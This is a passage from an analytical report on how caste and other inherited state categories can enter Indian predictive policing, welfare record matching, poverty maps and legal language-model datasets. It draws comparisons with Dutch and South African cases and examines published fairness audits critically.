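Much of the improvement comes from using a year of calls instead of a week. The full model adds a further 2 to 9 percentage points, with the smallest gain between 8 pm and midnight. Red and yellow boxes together captured about 95% of calls, but they cover two-fifths of the city. The red area alone is nearly 300 square kilometres, and the researchers estimate that police would need about 145 patrols for it.

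It is also unclear how much of this accuracy comes from population density. Delhi has farmland and forest as well as crowded markets, so a map of density alone might capture a large share of street crime in the top 20% of boxes. Sriram and colleagues leave population data for future work and do not report a comparison with such a map.

The researchers recommend changing patrols every week because the hotspots move, and they disagree with officers who think that 70–75% of street-crime locations stay the same. Their own figures partly support the officers, since about 90% of red boxes stayed red from one map to the next and almost all the others turned yellow. The changes still matter to police, because the researchers estimate that an outdated map could miss about five incidents a week.

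### Simulated experts

The model can also take predictions from police officers, as an extra group of points with its own weight. An officer might know about a new bus stop or a broken street light before any crime has happened there. Delhi Police had no such predictions on file, so the researchers simulated them. They randomly selected between 10% and 50% of the actual crimes from the week they wanted to predict, moved each one to a random point within 100, 500 or 1,000 metres, and gave these points to the model as expert advice.

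The score measured how quickly the model found the week's crimes as it worked down its list of boxes, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 the maximum. Without experts, the average score was 0.909. Knowing half of the coming crimes to within 100 metres raised it to 0.948, but knowing a tenth to within 1,000 metres lowered it to 0.904. Listing famous temples, flyovers, markets and metro stations as likely places didn't help either, because the past calls already covered them.

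No real officer has this kind of foresight, so the experiment shows how much accurate advice would help, not how accurate officers are. It also leaves out prejudice, since the simulated experts made only random errors. The errors of an officer who blamed one community for every theft would all point to the same settlement.

Sriram and colleagues suggest collecting the predictions through eBeat Book, an app that patrol officers already use to mark important places. The app also lists recently released criminals, and officers said they watch areas where people on bail are known to operate. An officer could therefore turn a suspicion about a person or a whole community into a point on the map. The point would not record caste, and nobody reading the data later could tell why the officer chose it. The model partly guards against this by learning how much weight to give the experts from how well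 their points matched real calls.

### What can still carry caste into the Delhi model

The model's only inputs are dates, times and coordinates, so it doesn't use caste names, history sheets or arrests. It predicts verified calls, which means police could repeatedly arrest the Pardhis of a settlement without raising the settlement's score. These are advantages over a model trained on arrests.

Location remains a possible proxy, but a weaker one than in the earlier example of the settlement, because the map marks where people are robbed rather than where suspects live. On one evening map, 171 of Delhi's 191 metro stations were in red or yellow boxes. A settlement would score highly only if many victims called from there or close by. Officers sent to a metro station because of the map could still mostly stop young men from one community, even though the model used no information about that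 community.

The records may still be uneven. An emergency enters the data only if someone calls, and the patrol officers who reach the caller decide whether a crime took place. The police had recorded coordinates for only about 60% of the events, so the researchers used Google's mapping service to find the rest from the written descriptions. They dropped calls that the service could not place, or that it placed more than five kilometres from the police station. This is a sensible check for errors, but it could remove a larger share of calls from unplanned settlements, where Narayan found that addresses worked badly. If it removed 30% of the calls from one settlement and 8% from everywhere else, the settlement would look safer than it was and might get too few patrols. The paper does not break down the dropped calls by neighbourhood.

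The absence of a caste field is documented, but any link to an inherited label is inferred. Sriram and colleagues do not report that Delhi Police has adopted the model. They show how to add other information to the formula and suggest population density, socio-economic indicators and weather. In the earlier fieldwork, both the police and the mapping company wanted officers to collect socio-economic data. An indicator such as the Scheduled Caste share of an area's population would put a state classification directly into the model.

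### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

Amsterdam's police introduced the Crime Anticipation System, which had an input of this kind, in 2014, and the national force began extending it to the rest of the country in 2017. The software divided the map into squares 125 metres across and estimated the risk of burglary, street robbery and some other crimes in each. Police planners used the highest-risk squares to direct patrols. The system's inputs included past crimes, the distance to the homes of known suspects, and neighbourhood figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office.

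Serena Oosterloo and Gerwin van Schie, in *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System" of the Dutch Police* (2018), discuss one of those figures, the number of "non-Western allochthones". An allochthone was someone with at least one parent born abroad, so a person born in Amsterdam to a mother born in Suriname counted as one. Statistics Netherlands classed people as Western if their family came from Europe, North America or Oceania, and as non-Western if it came from Africa, Latin America, Asia or Turkey, but it counted Indonesia and Japan as Western.

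The rule classed people with roots in some former Dutch colonies, such as Suriname and the Dutch Caribbean, as non-Western, but those with roots in Indonesia, once the Dutch East Indies, as Western. Statistics Netherlands justified the exception for Indonesia by citing the group's social, economic and cultural position, and noted that the group included many people born in the Dutch East Indies. The category therefore reflected a judgement about how similar people were to the Dutch majority, as well as where their parents came from. The crime system turned the category into a number that could raise or lower a street's risk score.

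The police reportedly dropped this input around 2017, when the system went national. Their reason is less certain than the date, and it affects what the change achieved. If they thought using ethnicity was wrong, they might also have checked whether other inputs, such as the number of people on benefits, were acting as proxies for it. But they may have dropped the input because it did not improve the predictions, in which case those other inputs may already have carried much of the same information. Statistics Netherlands stopped using the word "allochthone" in 2016 but kept the division into Western and non-Western until 2022, so the police seem to have dropped the category several years before the office that defined it.

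The link from category to model is documented in the Dutch case, but no one has established such a link for an Indian police system. The number also fits the definition of an inherited label, because Statistics Netherlands created it to describe the population and the police used it to predict burglaries.

### Systems that search for people

Indian states have mostly bought or built tools that retrieve information about individuals rather than forecast crime, but these tools still affect whom police suspect. For each tool, the table gives the strongest grade of evidence that public descriptions support.

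| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it | Link to an inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana: Integrated People Information Hub | Police files and other government records | A combined profile of one person | Police officers | Source-linked |
| Telangana: TSCOP | A photograph, compared with CCTNS and state databases | Possible matches | Patrol officers and investigators | Source-linked |
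| Uttar Pradesh: Trinetra | A photograph or search terms, compared with police and prison files | Possible matches and criminal histories | Patrol officers and investigators | Source-linked |
| Maharashtra: MahaCrimeOS AI | Complaints and other case papers | Summaries, suggested steps and draft letters | Investigating officers | Inferred |

Telangana's hub builds its profiles through entity resolution, which links records that appear to belong to the same person. Police value this because a suspect may use several names, addresses and phone numbers. But a wrong match can attach one man's police history to another man with the same name and village. Telangana does not appear to have published a full list of the hub's fields, so outsiders cannot tell whether caste is one of them or whether the software uses it for matching.

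Telangana's TSCOP app, launched in 2018, lets officers photograph someone on patrol and search police databases for the face. According to SFLC.in, the app is the subject of a public-interest case in the Telangana High Court.

Face searches can reproduce a police category even if the software recognises every community's faces equally well, because it compares a photograph only with those already on file. Suppose a community makes up 2% of a state's population but 20% of the people on file, and false matches fall on those people at random. The community will then receive 20% of the false matches, ten times its share of the population. Only people on file can be falsely matched, so police exposed the 16-year-old Pardhi in Bhopal to this risk by taking the teenager's photographs by force.

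Uttar Pradesh launched Trinetra in December 2018 with software from Staqu, an Indian start-up. According to press reports at the time, it held about 500,000 records from police and prison files. In 2024 Staqu announced Crime GPT, which lets officers search the state's criminal database with written or spoken questions. If the records include caste, an officer could ask for every known burglar of one caste in a district. The state's 2025 order to remove caste fields applies to CCTNS, and deleting caste data there would not by itself delete any copy in Trinetra. No public document shows whether Trinetra has a caste field.

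In February 2024, Maharashtra approved a company called MARVEL to help its police use AI, and in March 2026 the police recorded approval for an AI-powered investigation platform, according to Governance Now's *When police data becomes the algorithm* (2026). The platform appears to be MahaCrimeOS AI, which Microsoft and the state presented in December 2025 after a trial at 23 police stations in Nagpur. It helps officers with cybercrime cases, in which they have to read long complaints and write quickly to banks and phone companies. Complaints may contain caste names, but nobody has published evidence that these change the software's suggestions. According to the Governance Now column, the two approvals don't show that Maharashtra has deployed a biased prediction system.

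Police can also use a system for new purposes after buying it. SFLC.in reports that the Delhi High Court authorised facial recognition in 2018 to trace missing children, and that Delhi Police later used it to screen crowds at political rallies and protests.

### The national framework of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, told a fingerprint conference in New Delhi that his ministry was preparing a national system to prevent crimes before they happen. The ministry's press release, *Union Home Minister and Minister of Cooperation Shri Amit Shah addresses the inaugural session* (2026), describes a "predictive policing framework" that will use AI, machine learning and pattern analysis to identify repeat offenders and criminal networks that operate across state borders. The ministry named no model, supplier or launch date.

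It did list the available data: 12.9 million fingerprint records, 22.9 million prisoner records, about 991,000 records of drug offenders and 365,000 of human trafficking, as well as the records in CCTNS. The ministry puts the CCTNS total at 376.8 million and in one place calls all of them FIRs. This is implausible, since police registered about 5.86 million FIRs through the network in 2025 and would need 64 years at that rate to reach the total. Elsewhere in the same release, the ministry calls them "digital records", which is more plausible. The difference would matter for a model trained on these records, because an FIR describes an alleged offence, while other police records may describe only a suspicion.

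Shah argues for the framework partly on the grounds that each state has its own police force, so a burglar who moves between three states may look like a first offender in each. Fingerprints can link the three cases without reference to caste. Shah also argued that stored data is a burden until police analyse it. SFLC.in is critical of these systems but accepts that Indian forces are overworked and short of staff.

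Besides matching, Shah wanted teams in every state to study crime patterns, and IANS's *Use AI, ML to convert data into intelligence against criminals* (2026) quotes him as saying "We also need profiling". The ministry says a Modus Operandi Bureau, which studies how offenders work, will extend this work. Its release does not define "repeat offender" or "offender profile". If software compared the "method" in a Madhya Pradesh history sheet with the details of an unsolved burglary, it could return a suspect on the basis of an officer's opinion.

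The framework draws on the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which contains inherited labels because its records come from arrest forms with caste boxes and, in at least one state, history sheets. It is unknown whether the framework will use those fields. A rule that defined repeat offenders only by their convictions would exclude people whom police merely suspect, but it would have the same weakness as the state habitual offender laws.

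### Missing audits by community

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of an Indian police system's outputs by caste, tribe or religion. Shah called for third-party audits, along with access logs, cybersecurity and penalties for misuse. Audits of that kind would check who opened a database and why, but not necessarily whether software wrongly flags Pardhis more often than other people.

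SFLC.in says that officials often refuse information requests about these systems, citing commercial confidentiality or broad legal exemptions, and that the public therefore can't see training data, accuracy figures or contracts.

Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* comes closest to a breakdown by community, though it studies police stations rather than software. It compared areas with unusually dense policing with estimates of their Muslim population. After excluding some areas, it found that nearly half of the rest had a larger Muslim share than the city average of 12.86%. It argues that facial recognition will therefore almost inevitably affect Muslims disproportionately, but says that its data can't prove intent. To interpret the finding, a reader would also need to know what share of Delhi's other areas exceed the average.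 If nearly half of them do too, dense policing and Muslim population may be unrelated.

Sriram and colleagues tested their model by week and time of day but not by type of neighbourhood. They have released a masked version of their data, so other researchers can check the accuracy results and try simpler methods. But if the masking moved the coordinates, nobody outside the project can match the calls to real neighbourhoods. Delhi Police has the original records and could compare the predictions with actual calls in each area. The 2011 census gives the Scheduled Caste share of each area's population, but it has no count of denotified tribes.

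## Welfare checks and poverty maps

Telangana checks welfare claims with Samagra Vedika, software that the Hyderabad company Posidex Technologies developed in 2016 for the city's police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state government tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The software uses entity resolution to match records, and a wrong match can cause a family to lose its food rations.

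### From application to decision

Telangana's ration cards let poor households buy subsidised grain. To qualify, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, own no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and have no member with a regular job. The state has joined as many as 30 databases to check these conditions, according to *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (Pulitzer Center, 2024), an investigation by the Indian journalism group The Reporters' Collective with Al Jazeera.

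The databases include records of pensions, property, vehicles and electricity connections. They do not all share an identity number, so the software has to match people mainly by name and address. The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020) reports that a senior official promoted the system to the central government as a way to link records without Aadhaar numbers.

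Amnesty International set out the likely steps in a 2024 technical study. Posidex has not published its code, so Amnesty relied on the state's presentation to the World Bank and on how such software usually works. Telangana had over 380 million records. Checking each one against every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so the program first cleans the entries and sorts them into blocks of records that might plausibly match. Within each block, it compares pairs of records field by field and scores how likely they are to be the same person. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches, and the program then groups matching records into one profile.

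The system then applies the eligibility rules and marks the application as ineligible if the applicant's profile now includes a car. An official makes the decision and may overrule the software, but has to give reasons and evidence for doing so, which takes more work than accepting the result.

### How two men become one

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016 and only in 2021 rejected her application for renewal, on the grounds that the family owned a car. Samagra Vedika had matched her husband, Syed Ali, who had pulled a rickshaw, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

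Nobody has published the two men's full records, but a pair of invented records with the same names shows how this can happen. The score for each field here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both entries. This is a simple method, and Posidex may use a different one.

| Field | Ration file | Vehicle register | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Syed Ali | Syed Hyder Ali | 0.80 |
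| Father's name | Syed Hassan | Sayed Hussain | 1.00 |
| Address | 41 Yakutpura Hyderabad | Yakutpura Hyderabad | 0.80 |

Syed is a title used by families who trace their descent to the Prophet Muhammad, so many unrelated men have it, and Ali is also common. Only "Hyder" distinguishes "Syed Hyder Ali" from "Syed Ali". The program can't treat a missing word as proof of a different person, because clerks often leave out part of a name or reduce it to an initial. Many Telugu speakers put a family name first and shorten it, as in "N Radha Murali Krishna", one of Amnesty's examples. Another database might list the same man as "N Radha Muralee Krishna".

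The fathers' names share no word as written. But clerks spell Urdu and Telugu names in English letters by ear, so matching programs often compare sounds rather than spellings. Soundex, an old and widely used method, gives "Syed" and "Sayed" the same code, but it also gives the same code to "Hassan" and "Hussain", which are different names.

If the name counts for half of the total and the other two fields for a quarter each, the pair scores:

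(0.5 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 1.00) + (0.25 × 0.80) = 0.85

With a threshold of 0.80, the program matches the rickshaw puller to another man's record and lists him as a car owner. Without the sound rule, the score would have been 0.60 and the program would have treated the men as two people. But it would also have missed any real car owner whose father appears as "Syed Hussain" in one file and "Sayed Husain" in the other. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would similarly miss some real car owners. A date of birth would probably have distinguished the two men, but only some of the databases include one.

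Strict matching causes the opposite problem. India's rural jobs programme pays workers by linking their job card, Aadhaar number and bank account. In *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), a researcher at the civil-society group LibTech India says that many Adivasis have several names or spellings, and that one wrong letter can stop their wages. People whose names officials spell inconsistently can therefore lose out under either strict or loose matching.

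### How many cards were wrongly cancelled

The Reporters' Collective investigation found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Errors by Samagra Vedika cannot account for all of these decisions, because the system did not exist for the first two years. The state also says most of the people it removed were not entitled to the food.

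S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations. The state's High Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On appeal, the Supreme Court called that ruling "cryptic" in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022). It ordered field verification of all the cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, and told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks officials had made before the cancellations. The petition put the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million. According to The News Minute, the judges noted that the state had used 17 parameters.

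By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The investigation concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but this is a share of the processed applications. Approved applications made up only 0.8% of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. The true share could be well above 0.8%, because many families may never have applied, but below 7.5% if people with a good case were the most likely to apply. Some families may also have become eligible after losing their cards. The approvals show that thousands of households were entitled to a card when officials finally checked, but 7.5% isn't the software's error rate.

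The government's own figures are harder to interpret. Jayesh Ranjan, the head of the state's IT department, said in 2019 that the system could produce a person's "digital footprint" with about 96% accuracy. The state has also said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 applicants own a car, and the software finds 95% of them but wrongly assigns a car to 2% of everyone else. It would flag 4,750 people correctly and 1,900 wrongly. Its overall accuracy would be almost 98%, but more than a quarter of the people it flagged would have no car.

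Amnesty argues that the state has a reason to accept such errors, because it has to find fraud to justify the system's cost. Ranjan replies that the state tries to minimise both kinds of error, and that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The objection is reasonable, and nobody has compared the two methods' error rates. But a family refused after a visit at least knew which official had come. When Bee traced the car's real owner, officials admitted the mistake and then refused her again, saying her family earned too much.

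### Ration cards since the investigation

In November 2023 the High Court ruled that another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. The software had listed her family as owning a car, although her husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024.

South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state invited new applications that month and kept Samagra Vedika to check them. Ranjan told the site that the software now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, up from 84%. He also said the investigation had highlighted only one wrongly excluded applicant, but the investigation's reporters had visited three of the roughly ten families in the Supreme Court petition and confirmed the error in each case. Masood said at the time that the Supreme Court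 was still hearing his case, and no final ruling appears to be public.

The state has since issued many more cards. The total rose from 9.47 million in mid-2025 (Deccan Chronicle, *Telangana*) to 10.54 million a year later, covering 34 million people (Deccan Chronicle, *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*, 2026). The number of people covered is equal to about 96% of the number counted in the state's 2024 caste survey. Many families who lost their cards have probably got new ones, but the totals don't show how many, or how long they went without.

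Checks of this kind may soon become more common. The Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy reported that in November 2026 the central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders across India, after a study by its food department found that some cardholders had cars, air conditioners or government jobs. This will require matching cars to households. The national statistics ministry, MoSPI, held a summit in April on making government databases compatible, partly to help target welfare programmes.

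Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, and Jammu and Kashmir have similar projects to combine family records. In Haryana, thousands of people lost their pensions because the family database wrongly listed them as dead, according to The Reporters' Collective. A journalist on that investigation told Rebelo that officials treated such mistakes as routine administrative errors, not as failures of the technology.

### Is caste part of the match?

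According to public descriptions, Samagra Vedika compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. Neither this list nor the published eligibility rules for a ration card include caste. No document shows that caste affects the system's output.

Caste may still be in the joined data. The state built the system on a 2014 household survey, which recorded 105 indicators for 36 million people, according to *Samagra Kutumba Survey*, an article by Sharma, a scientist at the government's National Informatics Centre. The survey reportedly asked for caste, but the state has not published a list of the fields it carried over. The Reporters' Collective mentions caste as a planned field in a different project, the central government's proposed Social Registry.

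Family trees could reveal caste even if the state had left out the caste column. In 2020 a reporter watched an official type in the names of a well-known sportsperson and their father. The system returned 12 records, then a family tree that included a sibling whom no government record had listed as one. The official said that only very senior police and other law enforcement officers could see these trees. Because most Indians marry within their caste, anyone who knows one relative's caste can usually guess the caste of the others. This link is inferred, since nobody has shown that officers use the trees to work out caste.

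Nobody appears to have counted wrongly cancelled cards by caste or religion. The Supreme Court did not ask for such a count, and the re-verification figures are only totals. The two best-known victims are Muslim women in Hyderabad. Their cases became known partly through a non-profit in the city, so they can't show whether the software makes more mistakes with Muslim names. However, a community in which many people share a few names would be more exposed to false matches.

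Amnesty planned to submit made-up records to EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, to check whether it wrongly matched some groups more often than others. The software cost too much, and Amnesty gave up after a year of work. Even a completed test would have examined the general product, not Telangana's settings for it. The state could learn more by visiting a random sample of the families whose cards it cancelled, checking whether they were eligible, and asking them their caste.

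### Estimating poverty from night lights

Governments can also target aid by estimating how poor each place is, without matching individual records. Togo used satellite images and mobile phone data to direct relief money during the pandemic. Satellite images don't record caste, so such a map might seem unaffected by state classifications.

Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, tested this on Indian villages. Their dataset covered 525,255 villages, with poverty rates for 2011 and, for about 70% of the villages, a record of whether every household had full access to electricity in 2001. The satellite measured average brightness at night on a scale from 0 to 63, in squares about a kilometre across. They trained two kinds of model on 20 of India's 36 states and territories and tested them on the rest. The simpler one, a linear regression, has this form:

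estimated poverty = β₀ + β₁ log(brightness) + β₂ latitude + β₃ longitude

Training sets the four β values. The other model, a random forest, averages many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns from the same inputs. Neither model used caste or tribe as an input.

To look for bias, Kondmann and Zhu paired each village that had an above-median share of Scheduled Tribe (ST) residents with the most similar village below the median, based on location, population, actual poverty and electrification. If the true poverty rate in both villages is 35%, and the model estimates 37% for the village with the higher ST share and 36% for its match, the gap is one percentage point. Errors that affect both villages equally cancel out. They did the same for Scheduled Castes (SC). The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

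| Villages and estimate | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| ST villages, poverty | +1.09 | +1.21 |
| ST villages, electrification | −1.27 | −0.90 |
| SC villages, poverty | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| SC villages, electrification | +0.27 | +0.14 |

The models made ST villages look poorer and less electrified than they were, relative to similar villages, and made SC villages look slightly richer and more electrified. If a government used the random forest's estimates of the number of poor people to divide money among villages, an SC village with a true poverty rate of 35% would get about 1% less than a similar village, and an ST village would get about 3% more.

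These gaps are small compared with the models' ordinary errors. The random forest explained only 32% of the variation in poverty between villages, which implies a typical error of around 18 percentage points for a single village. A village council would have more reason to worry about that error than about these gaps. But the gaps are consistent, so they don't cancel out over thousands of villages as ordinary errors partly do.

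Kondmann and Zhu suggest that ST villages may be darker because governments invest less in infrastructure there than in equally poor villages elsewhere. SC residents are spread more evenly across India's villages, and the satellite may pick up light from brighter places nearby. They had no data to test either explanation. Both models erred in the same direction, so the cause is more likely to be the light data than the choice of algorithm.

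More than half of the villages in the full dataset have no ST residents, so a village with a single ST family could count as "above median". This probably makes the measured gap smaller than the gap for villages where nearly everyone is ST. The "actual" poverty rates are also estimates, which other researchers derived from household assets recorded in the Socio-Economic and Caste Census. If those estimates were less accurate for ST villages, some of the apparent bias would come from them.

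Later research has looked for similar errors elsewhere. *Fairness and Representation in Satellite-Based Poverty Maps* (2023), by Emily Aiken, Esther Rolf and Joshua Blumenstock, used surveys and satellite data from ten countries and found that errors differed systematically between urban and rural areas. The study does not cover caste. The Indian audit relied on the census's village counts of SC and ST residents, so nobody could repeat it for denotified tribes.

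### South Africa's missing townships

Merging categories in state records can hide an old division. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, South Africa's apartheid government forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of urban areas and into townships. The townships had small, uniform plots and received much less public money than the suburbs. In 2011, twenty years after the country repealed its apartheid laws, the national statistics office's land-use map put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same class, "formal residential".

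The label can mislead even though it contains no racial term to delete. For example, if a suburb of 10,000 people and a township of 40,000 each have five clinics, a planner who sees them as one class will find one clinic for every 5,000 residents. The suburb actually has one for every 2,000 and the township one for every 8,000. *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) reports that the official map affects budgets in this way because the government uses the census to allocate public spending.

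Raesetje Sefala, a computer scientist who grew up in a township, set out to distinguish townships from other formal residential areas in South Africa. In *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) started with the 1,655 places that contained formal residential areas. They recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in different parts of the country, with at least one from each of the nine provinces. Each student reviewed the whole list and marked the townships, often after asking relatives who lived nearby. The team classified a place as a township if at least three students marked it as one, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another source also listed it as one.

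The new labels still covered whole areas, including empty land. A model trained on a version of them got 61% of pixels right but did barely better than chance once the researchers accounted for the large amount of farmland. They added the locations of 12.5 million buildings, drew a circle around each, and gave each circle its neighbourhood's label. They labelled everything else as background. Accuracy rose to 93%, and to 96% when they reduced the 12 classes to four.

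The finished dataset has 6,768 satellite images from 2006 to 2017. The 550 images from 2011, which cover the whole country, have a label for every pixel: wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential or background. The non-wealthy class includes townships, villages and informal settlements, while the wealthy class includes suburbs, farms and smallholdings. The final labels therefore distinguish townships from suburbs but not from villages. They also put a rich household in a township in the non-wealthy class.

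The team found that townships had much less land than suburbs and that over 70% of South Africa's land was vacant. They also used a model to estimate how Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, changed between 2011 and 2017. Of the vacant land that developers built on, about 60% became wealthy neighbourhoods and about 30% became non-wealthy ones. These estimates are preliminary because the team had no 2017 labels to check them against. In the same estimates, only about 45% of wealthy pixels were still wealthy six years later. Real neighbourhoods rarely change that fast, so much of the apparent change probably comes from errors or from differences between the images. The finding about new construction is more credible because a separate study of Gauteng also found that wealthy housing dominated.

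In January 2024 the team shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute that advises the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala wants the government to label townships in its own records too. A health department can use a map to find townships, but insurers can also use it to decide where to charge more, and lenders can use it to turn people down. The researchers recognised this risk, and DAIR, the research institute where Sefala works, offers the dataset only for non-commercial use and through a request form.

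## Court records and language models

When someone arrested in Uttar Pradesh applies for bail, the judge's order normally retells the police account of the case. If an officer wrote a suspect's caste into the FIR, as in Etawah, the caste can reappear in the order. District courts upload these orders to a public website, and researchers download them in bulk to train legal software.

### The Hindi Legal Documents Corpus

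For *HLDC*, Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) collected 912,568 Hindi documents from district courts across Uttar Pradesh, concerning cases filed between May 2019 and May 2021. The courts had uploaded scans, so the team used character-recognition software to convert them to text. The team downloaded 1.22 million files and discarded about a quarter of them, mainly duplicates, English documents, and files that were very short or very long.

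The team then masked personal details. A program used the same tag, meaning "name", to replace every word that appeared in its lists of first names, surnames, places and titles. The titles included "Pandit", which often indicates a Brahmin. Another rule masked phone numbers. Kapoor and colleagues describe no step for removing the names of castes or tribes.

Suppose an order states that police arrested Ramesh Pasi in the Pasi settlement and that the complainant belongs to a Scheduled Caste. Pasi is both a surname and the name of a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh. If "Pasi" is on the surname list, the program masks it in both places. Otherwise, it masks neither. In both cases, the program leaves in the words "Scheduled Caste" and any mention of the Prevention of Atrocities Act. A mention of the Act reveals something about both sides, because its main offences require a victim from a Scheduled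 Caste or Tribe and an accused person from neither.

A model could also infer the region from the word that introduces an address, even after the program has masked the address itself. The word *sakin* usually means "resident of" in Indian court papers, though Kapoor and colleagues translate it as "motionless". It appears 11,614 times in the corpus, and 63.8% of those uses come from six districts in the east of the state.

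The corpus is at best source-linked to caste, since nobody appears to have published a count of the community names left in it. Researchers could easily make such a count, because Kapoor and colleagues give them access for non-commercial use through a request form. The Allahabad High Court's 2025 ruling against naming caste in FIRs came too late to affect any of the documents in the corpus.

Nearly a third of the documents are bail applications. The team removed those that its program could not divide into sections properly, which left 176,849. A model receives the facts and both sides' arguments, but not the judge's reasoning, and must predict whether the judge granted bail. A model that always predicted "granted" would be right in 62% of cases. The best models reached 82% when the training and test cases came from the same districts. On 17 districts left out of training, the best score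 was 78%.

Even with names masked, a model is still trained to predict judges' decisions, so it could learn any bias in those decisions from the remaining clues. Kapoor and colleagues want the software to give judges an initial analysis, not replace them, but a biased analysis could still influence a judge with hundreds of applications to get through.

Other researchers have since reused the corpus. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (2024) trained another bail model on it, and *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) combined Indian case text with photographs from the Illinois prison system to test models that also read images. *IBPS* (2025) fine-tuned language models on a separate set of more than 150,000 High Court bail cases to predict the outcome and write reasons for it.

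The High Court dataset has a field for past criminal records. If the courts treated arrests as part of a criminal record, this field would count against people whom police arrest repeatedly for petty offences, such as the Kuchbandhiya women in Jabalpur.

### Fairness tests on legal text

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, tested a bail model for religious bias. They took 10,000 cases from the Hindi corpus and reduced each to five keywords and two types of crime. They used this data to train a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of simple questions. They then swapped Hindu names for Muslim ones, and the reverse, and compared the tree's estimated probability that the judge would refuse bail. The overall gap was 23.7 percentage points. It was 48 points for theft, 38 for dowry cases, 7 for murder and 5 for drugs.

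The design probably makes the gap larger than it would be if the model read the whole case, because the name was one of only seven inputs.

It is also unclear which religion the tree favoured. In 11 murder cases where it had predicted that bail would be refused, substituting Hindu names changed the prediction to "granted" 69 times, and Muslim names did so 53 times. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. The paper describes the first result as favouring Hindus and the second as a bias against them. But Hindu names caused more changes in both directions, which could also happen if the researchers tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones.

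Judges granted bail in 36% of the sample's cases, compared with 62% in the full bail corpus. A random sample of 10,000 should have come much closer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The two figures would nearly match if someone had swapped the codes for "granted" and "refused", an error that would also reverse the direction of the results.

It also doesn't explain why a corpus with masked names still contained so many names. The masking program may have missed them, or the team may have used an earlier version of the corpus, since two team members had helped build it. In one example, the tree's inputs included "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals". Even without the name, the alleged offence would often suggest a Muslim defendant.

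The study tested only religion. First names such as Kishore and Jayaram suggest that someone is Hindu but reveal little about caste, so the results are no evidence of whether the model treats castes equally.

In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) did test language models for caste bias, but with invented cases instead of court records. They combined 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code with about 100 situations and gave the person in each situation one of 7 caste identities, 6 religions, 32 regions or 2 genders. This produced about 74,000 prompts on whether the law applied, such as whether planting a tree is murder. The correct answer never depended on the person's identity.

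Their fairness score is the share of law-and-situation pairs for which a model gives the same answer for every identity. They combined it with F1, a measure of accuracy that gives no credit for answering "no" every time:

safety score = 2 × fairness × F1 / (fairness + F1)

The combination is useful because LLaMA-2, one of the two small Meta models tested, answered "no" to every prompt before fine-tuning. Its answers were fair, since they never varied with identity, but they were useless, so its safety score was close to zero. Fine-tuning on similar prompts raised both models' scores, and prompts without identities worked about as well as prompts with them.

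Fairness scores for caste can't be compared with those for the other identities, because the score depends on how many groups each identity has. A model that made random errors on 1% of prompts, regardless of identity, would give all 7 castes the same answer about 93% of the time, but all 32 regions the same answer only about 72% of the time. The score also doesn't show which caste a model disadvantages. Neither original model had been fine-tuned on the court corpus in this experiment, so any caste effect in them came from their general training.

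### Castes in GPT-4's stories

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Odisha and Tamil Nadu. In half of the prompts, they asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They looked up each caste in the central and state lists and classed it as SC, ST, OBC or General, the official term for castes on none of those lists.

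For each kind of story, the researchers requested 100 from scratch, 100 by attaching the earlier stories and asking for "another", and 100 by asking for "a different" one. The stories written from scratch overrepresented General castes. In birth stories, their share exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 points in Odisha, the state with the smallest gap. In stories about death, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

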